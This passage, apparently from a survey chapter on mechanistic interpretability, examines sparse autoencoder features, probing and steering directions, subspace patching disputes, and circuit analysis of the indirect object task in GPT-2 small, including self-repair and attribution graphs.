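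Sampling from the top can also fail when a feature's highest activation occurs only on the marker that opens every text. Ronge and colleagues list such features, including one with a label about the word "this". Anyone who collects that feature's top examples gets opening markers unless they discard that position, as Paulo and colleagues did for the Gemma models.

### How much context a feature depends on

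Ronge and colleagues tested three features with labels about coffee on single words and short phrases:

- The feature for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" is active after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink is poison. It is inactive on "coffee" alone.
- The feature for topics related to coffee is active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa".
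- The feature for "mentions of coffee and related terms" is active on "coffee" whatever surrounds it.

A reader couldn't guess these differences from the labels but can see them easily in a few well-chosen contexts. The test was small and used hand-picked phrases, so it shows that such differences exist but not how common they are. Image models have the same problem. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) points out that a feature labeled "dog" may respond to the whole animal or mainly to the texture of fur.

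The differences seem to come from the features and not just from the researchers' choice of text length. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each feature a learned coefficient for how persistent it is across tokens. Increasing the training texts from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median coefficient only from 0.122 to 0.151, a small change compared with the spread between features at any one length.

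Ma and colleagues studied the stronger claim that some features represent reasoning. They selected the 100 features in each SAE that best separated written reasoning from ordinary text, then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

The remaining features depended on more than a few tokens, so the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples to 248 of them. It wrote non-reasoning texts meant to activate each feature, and paraphrased reasoning texts to remove the activation. A non-reasoning text counted if it activated the feature above half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many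 responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

This is good evidence against the simple label "reasoning", but the test was demanding. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and also made the final classification. The researchers cut the original texts to 64 tokens, which leaves little room for a feature that follows a long argument. They also used the maximum activation over positions, so one active token made a whole text count as active. Ma and colleagues leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many features.

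### Features defined over whole passages

Some researchers have responded by changing the unit. Der and colleagues average the model's activation vectors over a whole turn of a conversation $T$,

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

where $x_t$ is now the vector at position $t$, and train an SAE on these averages. Each feature then has one activation per turn, and its context set contains turns without positions. Averaging smooths away details that vary from token to token and keeps what the tokens share.

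One of Der and colleagues' examples is the reply "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95." The right answer is 88. An ordinary SAE's strongest features on this reply concerned digits and numerical reasoning. The turn-averaged SAE also had an active feature for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle. Der and colleagues chose the example because it illustrated the contrast well, so it doesn't show how often the two SAEs differ in this way.

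Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a more systematic comparison in *Beyond Token Scale*. They averaged activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and sampled 1,000 features from each SAE. They counted a feature as high-level if at least six of ten contexts where it activated strongly shared a stable concept and no surface pattern, such as a fixed phrase, was enough to explain them. In the SAE trained to reconstruct chunk averages, 34.8% of the features were high-level, compared with 17.2% in an ordinary SAE. When they tested for backtracking in texts with telltale words such as "wait" removed, the chunk-level SAE detected 66% of the cases and the token-level SAEs detected under 5%.

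These features are useful for describing a passage, but they are further from the network's computation because the researcher computes the average. If the network stores the information about a river at one full stop, a feature of the average may show that the passage mentions a river, but not where that information is stored.

The two kinds of SAE are not interchangeable either. Der and colleagues found that their turn-averaged SAE had a reconstruction error of 0.097 on averages but 1.799 on individual tokens, which is worse than the error of 1 from always outputting zero.

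### What a context set can refute

The river sentences refute the claim that the feature is active on the word "river", since it is inactive at position 3 of the first sentence, but not the claim that it is active somewhere in every sentence about a river. A label therefore has to specify whether it applies to tokens or to whole passages before a context set can be evidence against it.

The set is hard to refute, because running the same texts again should give the same activations. It can't be used to refute a label that describes effects, because it contains only activations.

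Two context sets with different windows are not directly comparable, even for the same unit. If the model reads only the window, cutting off the river may change the activation at the full stop. If the model reads the full text and the window only divides it into excerpts, the share of active excerpts still depends on the window's length. For example, a feature that is active on one token in a thousand, independently of the neighbouring tokens, will be active at least once in about 3% of 32-token excerpts and about 23% of 256-token excerpts.

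Researchers can avoid both problems by running the model on the same full texts, using the same threshold and recording token positions in the full text. This doesn't work for a turn-averaged feature, which has no token positions. To compare it with a token-level feature, researchers have to reduce the token-level activations to one number per turn, and the result may depend on whether they use the sum or the maximum.

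## Explanations as directions and learned features

Projecting an activation vector onto a direction gives one number per token, so a direction is a unit like a neuron and can have a label and a context set. Researchers can also add the direction to the model's activations, remove it, or replace its value with the one from another run. These interventions can support stronger claims than a context set can, but people easily confuse those claims with each other.

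Interest in directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis. As *Scaling Monosemanticity* puts it, networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in their activation spaces. In symbols, the activation vector on input $x$ is roughly

$$h(x) \approx b + \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, $a_i(x)$ is how strongly the concept is present, and $b$ is a constant. Concepts combine by addition, and a stronger concept means a longer step in the same direction.

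Under the superposition hypothesis, networks also represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so at most 768 directions can be at right angles to each other. Far more can be nearly at right angles, and their overlaps cause little interference as long as few concepts are present at once.

### Reading, steering and use

Someone with a vector for "John has already appeared" may make any of three claims about it. The reading claim is that projecting the activations onto the vector shows whether John has already appeared. The use claim is that the model relies on the vector for its answer on ordinary inputs. The steering claim is that adding the vector to the activations changes the model's behaviour as expected from the concept.

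These claims come apart even in two dimensions. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the first is higher by 1 on average when a concept is present. The class means then differ by $(1, 0)$. Within each class, the activations vary with covariance

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

so they tend to rise and fall together. The next layer adds them up, which means it reads them with weights $(1, 1)$.

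A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from activations. If the variation is Gaussian, the best linear probe points along

$$\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is about 39 degrees away from the difference between the means. The second activation has the same average in both classes, but it shares most of the first one's noise, so subtracting it makes the concept easier to detect. At length 1 the probe is $(0.78, -0.62)$. A step of that size changes the next layer's readout by $0.78 - 0.62$, or about 0.16, whereas a unit step along $(1, 0)$ changes it by 1.

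| Direction | Accuracy of reading the concept | Change in the readout per unit step |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.8), the best probe | 80% | 0.16 |
| (1, 0), the difference between the means | 69% | 1.00 |
| (1, 1), the next layer's weights | 60% | 1.41 |

The accuracies assume that both classes are equally common. The best direction for reading is the worst for steering, and vice versa. The next layer uses the information about the concept, though less well than the probe does, and its readout differs between the classes by 1 on average. A researcher who steered with the probe and saw almost no change might wrongly conclude that the next layer ignores the concept.

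The gap can be larger in trained networks, where a feature can track a concept very well and still fail the steering test. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial languages and looked for interpretable features in them. In a model of simple English sentences, one feature was active only on adjectives. Forcing it to values across its whole range while the model wrote hardly changed the mix of nouns, verbs and adjectives. In a model of arithmetic expressions, another feature was active when exactly one more expression was needed. Forcing it high or low had no effect, and a sequence that needed eight more expressions still got eight. These models had only two layers, so the result doesn't show how common such features are in large models.

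### How a sparse autoencoder gets its features

A probe needs examples that someone has already sorted by concept. An SAE finds directions without them. It computes

$$f(h) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(h) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $h$ is the model's activation vector, $f(h)$ lists the feature activations, and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values, and in some designs small ones, to zero. Each feature has two vectors, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ that detects it and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ that it adds to the reconstruction. When people speak of a feature's direction, they usually mean the column. Training minimises

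$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(h))$$

where $S$ is a penalty that grows as more features are active or as their activations get larger. A common alternative, TopK, has no penalty and simply keeps the $k$ largest activations. In either case, the objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, and nothing in it refers to what the model does with $h$ afterwards.

The features therefore depend on the activations and on the analyst's choices, including the number of features (the dictionary size), the strength of the sparsity penalty, and the random seed that sets the starting weights.

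Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find units that are unique, complete and indivisible. They compared SAEs with different dictionary sizes on GPT-2 small. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in an SAE half its size, including one that was active on "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions, so the smaller SAE was incomplete.

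Other features in larger SAEs are more specific versions of features in smaller ones. For example, Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text.

*Sparsity.* Features can also merge as the dictionary grows. Suppose the model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can assign one to each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. With nine features, it can assign one to each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution, even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

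Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large SAE. The second SAE split a feature for Einstein into parts such as scientists, famous people, German, and words that start with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts are far from a full account of the features.

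The features an SAE learns depend on its random seed, which ought to be irrelevant. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using different seeds but the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other SAE. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight SAEs.

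Features that appear with only one random seed can still be easy to label. One such feature activated on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. A convincing label therefore doesn't show that another training run would learn the same feature.

### Stable subspaces

A study with many more seeds found less instability. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the others. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs. This average is the figure to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 42% and 30%, though they used different models, larger dictionaries and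 a stricter matching rule that also required the encoder vectors to match.

The type of SAE also affects how many features are unstable. Only 0.3% of features were unstable in an SAE with an ordinary sparsity penalty, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with about as many active features. Longer training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of the features in the TopK SAEs were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

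The unstable features from different seeds lie in similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues found the subspace that best captured one SAE's unstable directions, and it captured another SAE's unstable directions almost as well. They suggest that different seeds pick different axes within the same region.

They tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Twenty lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Features for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the region they came from.

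This makes the subspace a better candidate for an explanation object than the single unstable feature, but a less informative one. By one measure of dimensionality, the unstable features in GPT-2 spread over roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, so knowing that a feature lies in that subspace doesn't tell us much about what it is. Removing unstable features also did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, so they may not matter much for many purposes.

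All these comparisons count two directions as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. In the two-dimensional example, the probe and the difference between the means are 39 degrees apart, so they would count as a match, although one moves the readout six times as far as the other. A feature can therefore count as stable under this rule even if its effects vary.

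### Do the features survive rewording?

Even with a single SAE, the active features may change when a sentence is reworded. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) measured this for SAEs and similar networks on five language models. They used intersection over union to measure the overlap between the 20 most active features before and after each rewording. The rewordings ranged from replacing one word with a synonym to having a language model rephrase the sentence.

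GPT-2's SAE did worst. With one synonym, the overlap averaged 0.37 across layers and fell to 0.27 in the worst layer, which corresponds to keeping eight or nine of the 20 features. With a full rephrasing, the worst layer fell to 0.05, or about two features. The overlap was higher for Gemma 2 2B's SAE, averaging 0.78 with one synonym and 0.54 with a full rephrasing.

These numbers are weaker evidence against feature-based explanations than they look, because they don't measure what happens when someone rewords a sentence. Ladner and Althoff ran the model on several rewordings and recorded the range of each coordinate of the activation vector. These ranges define a box, and they used a gradient search to look for the point in the box that changed the top features most. Such a point can combine coordinates from different rewordings, so there may be no sentence that produces it. They also chose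 target words with many dictionary senses, which makes a change of features more likely.

Their main example has the same problem. In a sentence about culturing a sample, unrelated features replace the biology features for the word "culture". Changing "someone" to "somebody" only helped define the box, and the search removed the biology features.

Ladner and Althoff themselves also offer a reply. GPT-2 changes its next-token prediction in 21% of the smallest rewordings, and if the model's own computation changes, a good explanation should change with it. But the 21% comes from actual rewordings and the overlaps come from the search, so subtracting one from the other can't show how much of the instability comes from the SAE. Measuring the overlap on actual rewordings that leave the prediction unchanged would be more informative.

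### The dispute over subspace patching

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers can do an interchange intervention on that direction alone, which they call subspace patching. If $v$ is a unit vector, $h_A$ the activation on the source input and $h_B$ the activation on the input they are running, the patched activation is

$$h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v$$

This replaces the component along $v$ and leaves the orthogonal components unchanged. If the output changes as expected, it seems natural to conclude that the model stores the concept along $v$.

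Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that this conclusion can be an illusion. They give the example of a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x) \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0. The third varies with the input and affects the output.

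The network runs on $x = 1$ while the researcher patches in values from a run on $x = 5$. Patching the third unit gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as expected. But patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This patch takes the difference between the two inputs from the first unit and writes half of it into the second, which activates a pathway that is inactive on every real input.

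The researchers then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, where the model has to pass on whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching it has the desired effect on the output. They ran one search in an MLP layer that plays little part in the circuit described by Wang and colleagues, and another in the residual stream after that layer.

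| What the researchers patched | Reduction in the logit gap between the names | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| The best direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer had a far larger effect than patching the entire layer, and most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that has no effect by itself. The layer has 3,072 activations but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space can't affect the output. Many directions can therefore combine a part that has no effect by itself with a part that does affect the output.

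Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended the method, which some of them had helped to develop. They applied the illusion test to the third unit of the tiny network, which carries the signal. Removing the part of $(0, 0, 1)$ that the output ignores leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this vector gives 1.8, compared with 5 for the full direction. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test rejects the correct direction.

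This calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. The patching formula requires scaling it back to length 1, and it then gives an output of 5 and passes. But the suspicious direction also passes, because the tiny network has a single output and whatever remains after removing the ignored part always points the same way. The example therefore can't show whether the test works in GPT-2, where the layer writes to 768 dimensions.

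Wu and colleagues also disagree with Makelov and colleagues about the GPT-2 results. They regard flipping 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find any structure, since their own work often reaches much higher rates, such as about 85% in a study of the model Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit gap because several components often contribute to the same signal, so a component that closes almost half the gap matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

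The two groups disagree because they have different aims. Makelov and colleagues want patching to find the variable the model uses on ordinary inputs, so they count a patch that activates a dormant pathway as a failure, however well it controls the output. Wu and colleagues judge an explanation by whether interventions on the network have the effects that a simpler algorithm predicts. On that view, the strange directions reflect how networks distribute information, and calling them illusions is a mistake.

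Patching the whole MLP layer did not move the answer towards the other name, which is the most important result for judging whether the model uses the direction. If the layer passed the names' order on to later layers, replacing all its activations should have moved the answer at least somewhat that way. The remaining way to defend the claim is to suppose that the layer contains two signals that normally cancel, and that patching the direction alone changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent to theirs, but they find it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs.

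### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts are not represented along a single line. Leask and colleagues cite Engels and others, who found a group of GPT-2 SAE features whose reconstructions of the weekdays form a cycle.

If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, with Monday at $(1, 0)$ and Tuesday at $(0.62, 0.78)$, then Tuesday and Sunday have the same value along the first axis. That axis doesn't distinguish them, and any other single axis loses information in a similar way. Steering with a fixed vector also fails, because moving forward a day is a rotation, and no single vector can do that for every day. The step from Monday to Tuesday is $(-0.38, 0.78)$, but adding it to Thursday gives a point outside the circle that is closer to Thursday than to Friday.

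An SAE can still reconstruct the circle with just three features 120 degrees apart, at most two of them active at a time, and rotating all three gives an equally good solution. With seven features, it could assign one to each day. These solutions span the same plane with different directions, which could explain some of the disagreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose suggest something similar, and Gerasimov and colleagues cite an argument by Bhalla and others that such concepts allow several valid sets of SAE features.

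An explanation can treat the plane, or a curve within it, as its object. But more flexible shapes are easier to fit, and if the mapping can be any nonlinear function, a good fit may mean very little.

### What would refute a direction claim

"This is the direction for John has already appeared" can't be refuted until its author chooses between reading, steering and use.

Like a trigger label, the reading claim fails if the projection doesn't predict the concept on new texts that include likely counterexamples. Two good tests are a sentence that mentions John only once and one that repeats Mary. Weak steering isn't evidence against the claim, as the two-dimensional probe shows.

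The steering claim fails like an effect label, if adding the vector works no better than adding random vectors of the same length.

The claim that the model uses a direction is harder to refute. If removing the direction has no effect, that counts against the claim, but Hu and colleagues point out that later components sometimes compensate for a missing one. The evidence against use is stronger if patching the whole component also has no effect. A successful patch along the direction isn't enough to establish use, because it may have activated a dormant pathway.

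The author also has to say what information the direction carries, since different answers predict different results. Suppose the model is completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", and a researcher patches in the direction's value from a run on "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Anna gave the drink to". If the direction carries the position of the repeated name, the model should now favour "John", because the patched value marks the second name as the repeated one. If the direction carries only the fact that John has already appeared, the patch should weaken the preference for "Mary" without making the model favour "John". According to Makelov and colleagues, the signal Wang and colleagues found is mainly about position, so the model should favour "John" and the original label would be wrong.

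Finally, calling a direction "the" direction for a concept implies that it is the only one. This is false if a second direction passes the same tests, even if the first passes them all. Training another SAE with a new seed is an easy way to look for a second direction.

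## Explanations as circuits

A direction describes one part of a network, while a circuit describes how several parts work together. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define it on the network's computation graph, which has a set of nodes $V$ for the components and a set of edges $E$ for the connections between them. A circuit is a subgraph

$$S = (V_S, E_S) \quad \text{with} \quad V_S \subseteq V,\; E_S \subseteq E$$

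that contains at least one path from the inputs to the outputs.

A subgraph on its own can't be right or wrong. The usual claim is that it still produces a behaviour when researchers remove the rest of the network. Anyone who makes this claim has to settle five things first, and each of them can change the score:

- What counts as a node. It could be a whole attention head or a single neuron. Wang and colleagues chose attention heads.
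- Whether to select nodes or edges. Keeping a head as a node keeps everything it receives, whereas selecting edges makes it possible to keep the head and cut one of its inputs.
- Whether to distinguish token positions. A head may matter at "John" and do nothing useful at "store".
- What replaces the removed parts. This is the choice of ablation.
- Which output to compare. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, use both the ratio of the circuit's score to the model's and the share of inputs on which the two predict the same token.

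### What replaces the removed parts

Suppose a network's output is $h_1 + h_2$, where $h_1$ is 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, and $h_2$ is always 3. The full network outputs 4 or 2. A researcher proposes the circuit $\{h_1\}$ and tests it by overwriting $h_2$:

| Replacement for $h_2$ | Outputs of the circuit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Its average, 3 | 4 and 2 | 0 |
| Its value on another input, 3 | 4 and 2 | 0 |
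| Zero | 1 and −1 | 3 |

The circuit is perfect under mean ablation and badly wrong under zero ablation. Both results are correct, because $h_1$ explains why the output differs between inputs but not why the outputs are 4 and 2. The result also depends on the output measure. The gap between the two outputs is 2 in every row, so if the researcher measures only that gap, the circuit is perfect even under zero ablation.

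An average also depends on which texts it is taken over. If $h_2$ is 3 on the task's inputs but averages 2 over ordinary text, using the ordinary average gives an error of 1. Every sentence in Wang and colleagues' task repeats a name, so averages over those sentences would have kept the information that some name occurs twice, which the circuit is supposed to compute. They averaged over sentences with three different names instead.

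Replacing activations with values from a paired input can also miss parts of a circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two inputs in each pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them never changes the name, and the parts of the model that copy it look irrelevant. Mean ablation gave worse scores but more complete circuits.

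### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues' account of a circuit in GPT-2 small set the pattern for later work by listing the components, giving each a role, and testing the whole circuit numerically. They found the circuit by working backwards from the model's output with path patching, which replaces a head's output along chosen paths with its output on a sentence with three random names. If this shrinks the logit gap between the right and wrong names, those paths matter. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on.

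The result has seven classes of heads. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", they work as follows:

| Class | Where it is active | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "and" | Records that the token before this one is "John" |
| Duplicate token | second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and passes on its position |
| Induction | second "John" | Finds the "and" that followed the first "John", which also gives its position |
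| S-inhibition (4 heads) | final "to" | Makes the name movers attend less to "John" |
| Name mover (3 heads) | final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover (2 heads) | final "to" | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover (8 heads) | final "to" | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

The first three classes contain the other nine heads. The evidence for the name movers' role is good. On average, these heads give 59% of their attention to the right name. The researchers also calculated what a head would output if it attended only to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five most strongly promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

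### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit. For a set of heads $S$, let $F(S)$ be the average logit gap between the two names after mean-ablating every head outside $S$. Wang and colleagues used $F$ for three tests.

A circuit $C$ is faithful to a model $M$ if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. This difference was 0.46, or 13% of the model's gap of 3.56, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance.

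This is not enough, because a model may do the same job twice. Suppose two identical pathways each produce the right answer and the model needs only one of them. A circuit with one pathway is perfectly faithful and leaves out half of the mechanism. The completeness test therefore removes the same heads $K$ from both the circuit and the model, and requires

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

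to be small for every $K$ within the circuit. If $K$ is the one known pathway, the circuit is now empty while the model still works, and the omission shows up. There are far too many sets to try them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences for the real circuit, but a search for the worst sets found differences of up to 3.09. That is almost as large as the effect the circuit is supposed to explain, so the circuit fails the strict version of the test.

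Minimality means that each head is needed. Removing one head may change nothing if another can replace it, so the researchers could first remove a chosen set of other heads. Removing each head then changed the gap by at least 1% of the gap's original size. This low threshold mainly rules out heads that do nothing.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit with half as many heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers. Its gap differed from the model's by only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the larger circuit. It did much worse on completeness when the sets tested were random or whole classes of heads, although the search for the worst sets found similarly large differences for both circuits. A researcher who measured only faithfulness would have chosen the smaller circuit and never learned about the backups.

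### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers and the logit gap fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. This effect, called self-repair, is a serious problem for any method that measures importance by ablation, since the three name movers would have looked almost useless.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect with how much the logit of the correct next token falls when the head is removed. The direct effect is the amount the head's own output adds to that logit. If nothing later in the model reacted, removing the head would lower the logit by exactly that amount. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for 0.3.

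They found self-repair on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes. It is usually partial and varies widely from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeds the original effect, so removing a helpful head improves the prediction.

Some of this has nothing to do with backup heads. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. If $\ell$ is the original logit and $\Delta_{\text{head}}$ the change in the head's direct effect, then with no other reaction the logit changes by

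$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{head}}$$

With a logit of 10, a lost direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the change is $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$. The 2% increase in scale offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. The type of ablation also matters, because replacing an output with zeros can make the residual stream vector much shorter. For one head in Pythia 160M, zeroing a helpful output could raise the correct logit.

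The negative name movers also contribute. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads hedge the model's predictions, but later work suggests a different role. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of the heads on ordinary web text. When earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit. In "All's fair in love and", it lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

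The same mechanism explains part of the repair. The name movers predict "Mary", so the negative heads push "Mary" down. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads push "Mary" down less, which restores some of the lost gap. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to the two negative heads. Wang and colleagues had suggested that the compensation was caused by dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. But McDougall and colleagues also found evidence of copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so dropout is probably not the only cause.

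### Circuits at particular positions

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand and treated a head at one position as a different node from the same head at another. Many automatic methods dropped this distinction. A common one, edge attribution patching, estimates how much an output measure $m$ would change if an edge from node $u$ to node $v$ carried its value from another input:

$$g(u,v) \approx (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \nabla_v m$$

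Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original input, $z_u^*$ is its output on the other input, and the gradient $\nabla_v m$ measures how sensitive the measure is to the input of $v$. This takes much less computation than testing every edge separately. But when researchers add up the scores over positions, they can miss important edges. An edge that scores 5 at one token and −5 at another gets a total of 0, and the method discards it. An edge that scores 1 at each of ten tokens ranks above an edge that scores 8 at a single token, even though the second may be the crucial step.

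Haklay and colleagues measured both problems on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Allowing scores to cancel changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, while repeating one method on different samples of data changed 3.9%. Ranking edges by their total score instead of their largest score at any position changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% from resampling. They then scored each edge separately at each position, and added edges for attention from one position to another. On a task where the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, this gave equally faithful circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

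Ordinary sentences differ in length, so position 5 in one may not correspond to position 5 in another. Haklay and colleagues use what they call a schema to divide each sentence into labelled spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" can both be labelled as the subject. A language model can write the schema, but the choice of spans affects the result. One schema put all four digits of the starting year in a single span, and the small circuits found with it were less faithful than those found with a schema that separated the last two digits.

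Fixing the positions can also build the answer into a circuit. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the indirect object circuit on sentences where "Mary was happy" comes between the trip to the store and John's gift. Both names now occur twice, so an algorithm that removes repeated names has no name left to output.

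| Occurrences of "Mary" | Logit gap in the model | Logit gap in the circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model gets worse while the circuit doesn't because of how the test is set up. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive input only from the second "John", and the researchers replace their input from every other position with an average. The second "Mary" therefore can't affect those heads, and they always identify "John" as the repeated name. The full model's inputs aren't replaced in this way, and one of its S-inhibition heads splits its attention between the two names.

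### Circuits made of learned features

An attention head can do several jobs, so a circuit of heads may be too coarse to interpret. One alternative is to use sparse autoencoder features as nodes. An autoencoder never reproduces the activations exactly, so researchers usually add an error node that carries what its features miss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that one project's interpreted circuits of this type had a faithfulness of only 0.21. It also reports that removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, which means the readable part of the circuit depended on nodes that nobody had interpreted.

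At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs, which show how features lead to an output on one particular prompt. They replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a network trained to imitate the MLPs through sparse features, each of which reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. They also fix the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their values on the prompt. What remains between features is linear, so the effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ has a simple form, which *CLT-Forge* (2026) and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) both describe. In slightly simplified notation it is

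$$a_{s \to t} = z_s\; e_t^\top J\, d_s$$

where $z_s$ is the activation of the source, $d_s$ the vector it writes, $e_t$ the vector with which the target reads, and $J$ the linear map from one place to the other.

The error nodes make this replacement model agree exactly with the original. If an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder gives 7, the error node adds 3. On another prompt the MLP might output 4 and the transcoder 6, so the error would have to be −2, and keeping the old error of 3 would give 9. The exact agreement therefore holds by construction, even if the transcoder is terrible, but only on the given prompt. How much the graph explains depends on how much of the output passes through features rather than errors. If a target feature receives 3 from other features and 2 from error nodes, the graph leaves 40% of its input unexplained.

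Fixing the attention weights also leaves unexplained why heads attend where they do. In the indirect object circuit, the crucial step is that the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend. A graph with fixed attention would take as given that the name movers attend to "Mary" and show only what follows. Gao and colleagues make the same general criticism and note that later work has made some progress on explaining attention.

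The graphs are still useful despite these limits. Researchers can use the open-source tool *circuit-tracer* to set a feature to a new value and see whether the output changes as the graph suggests, which is a much better test than agreement on the original prompt.

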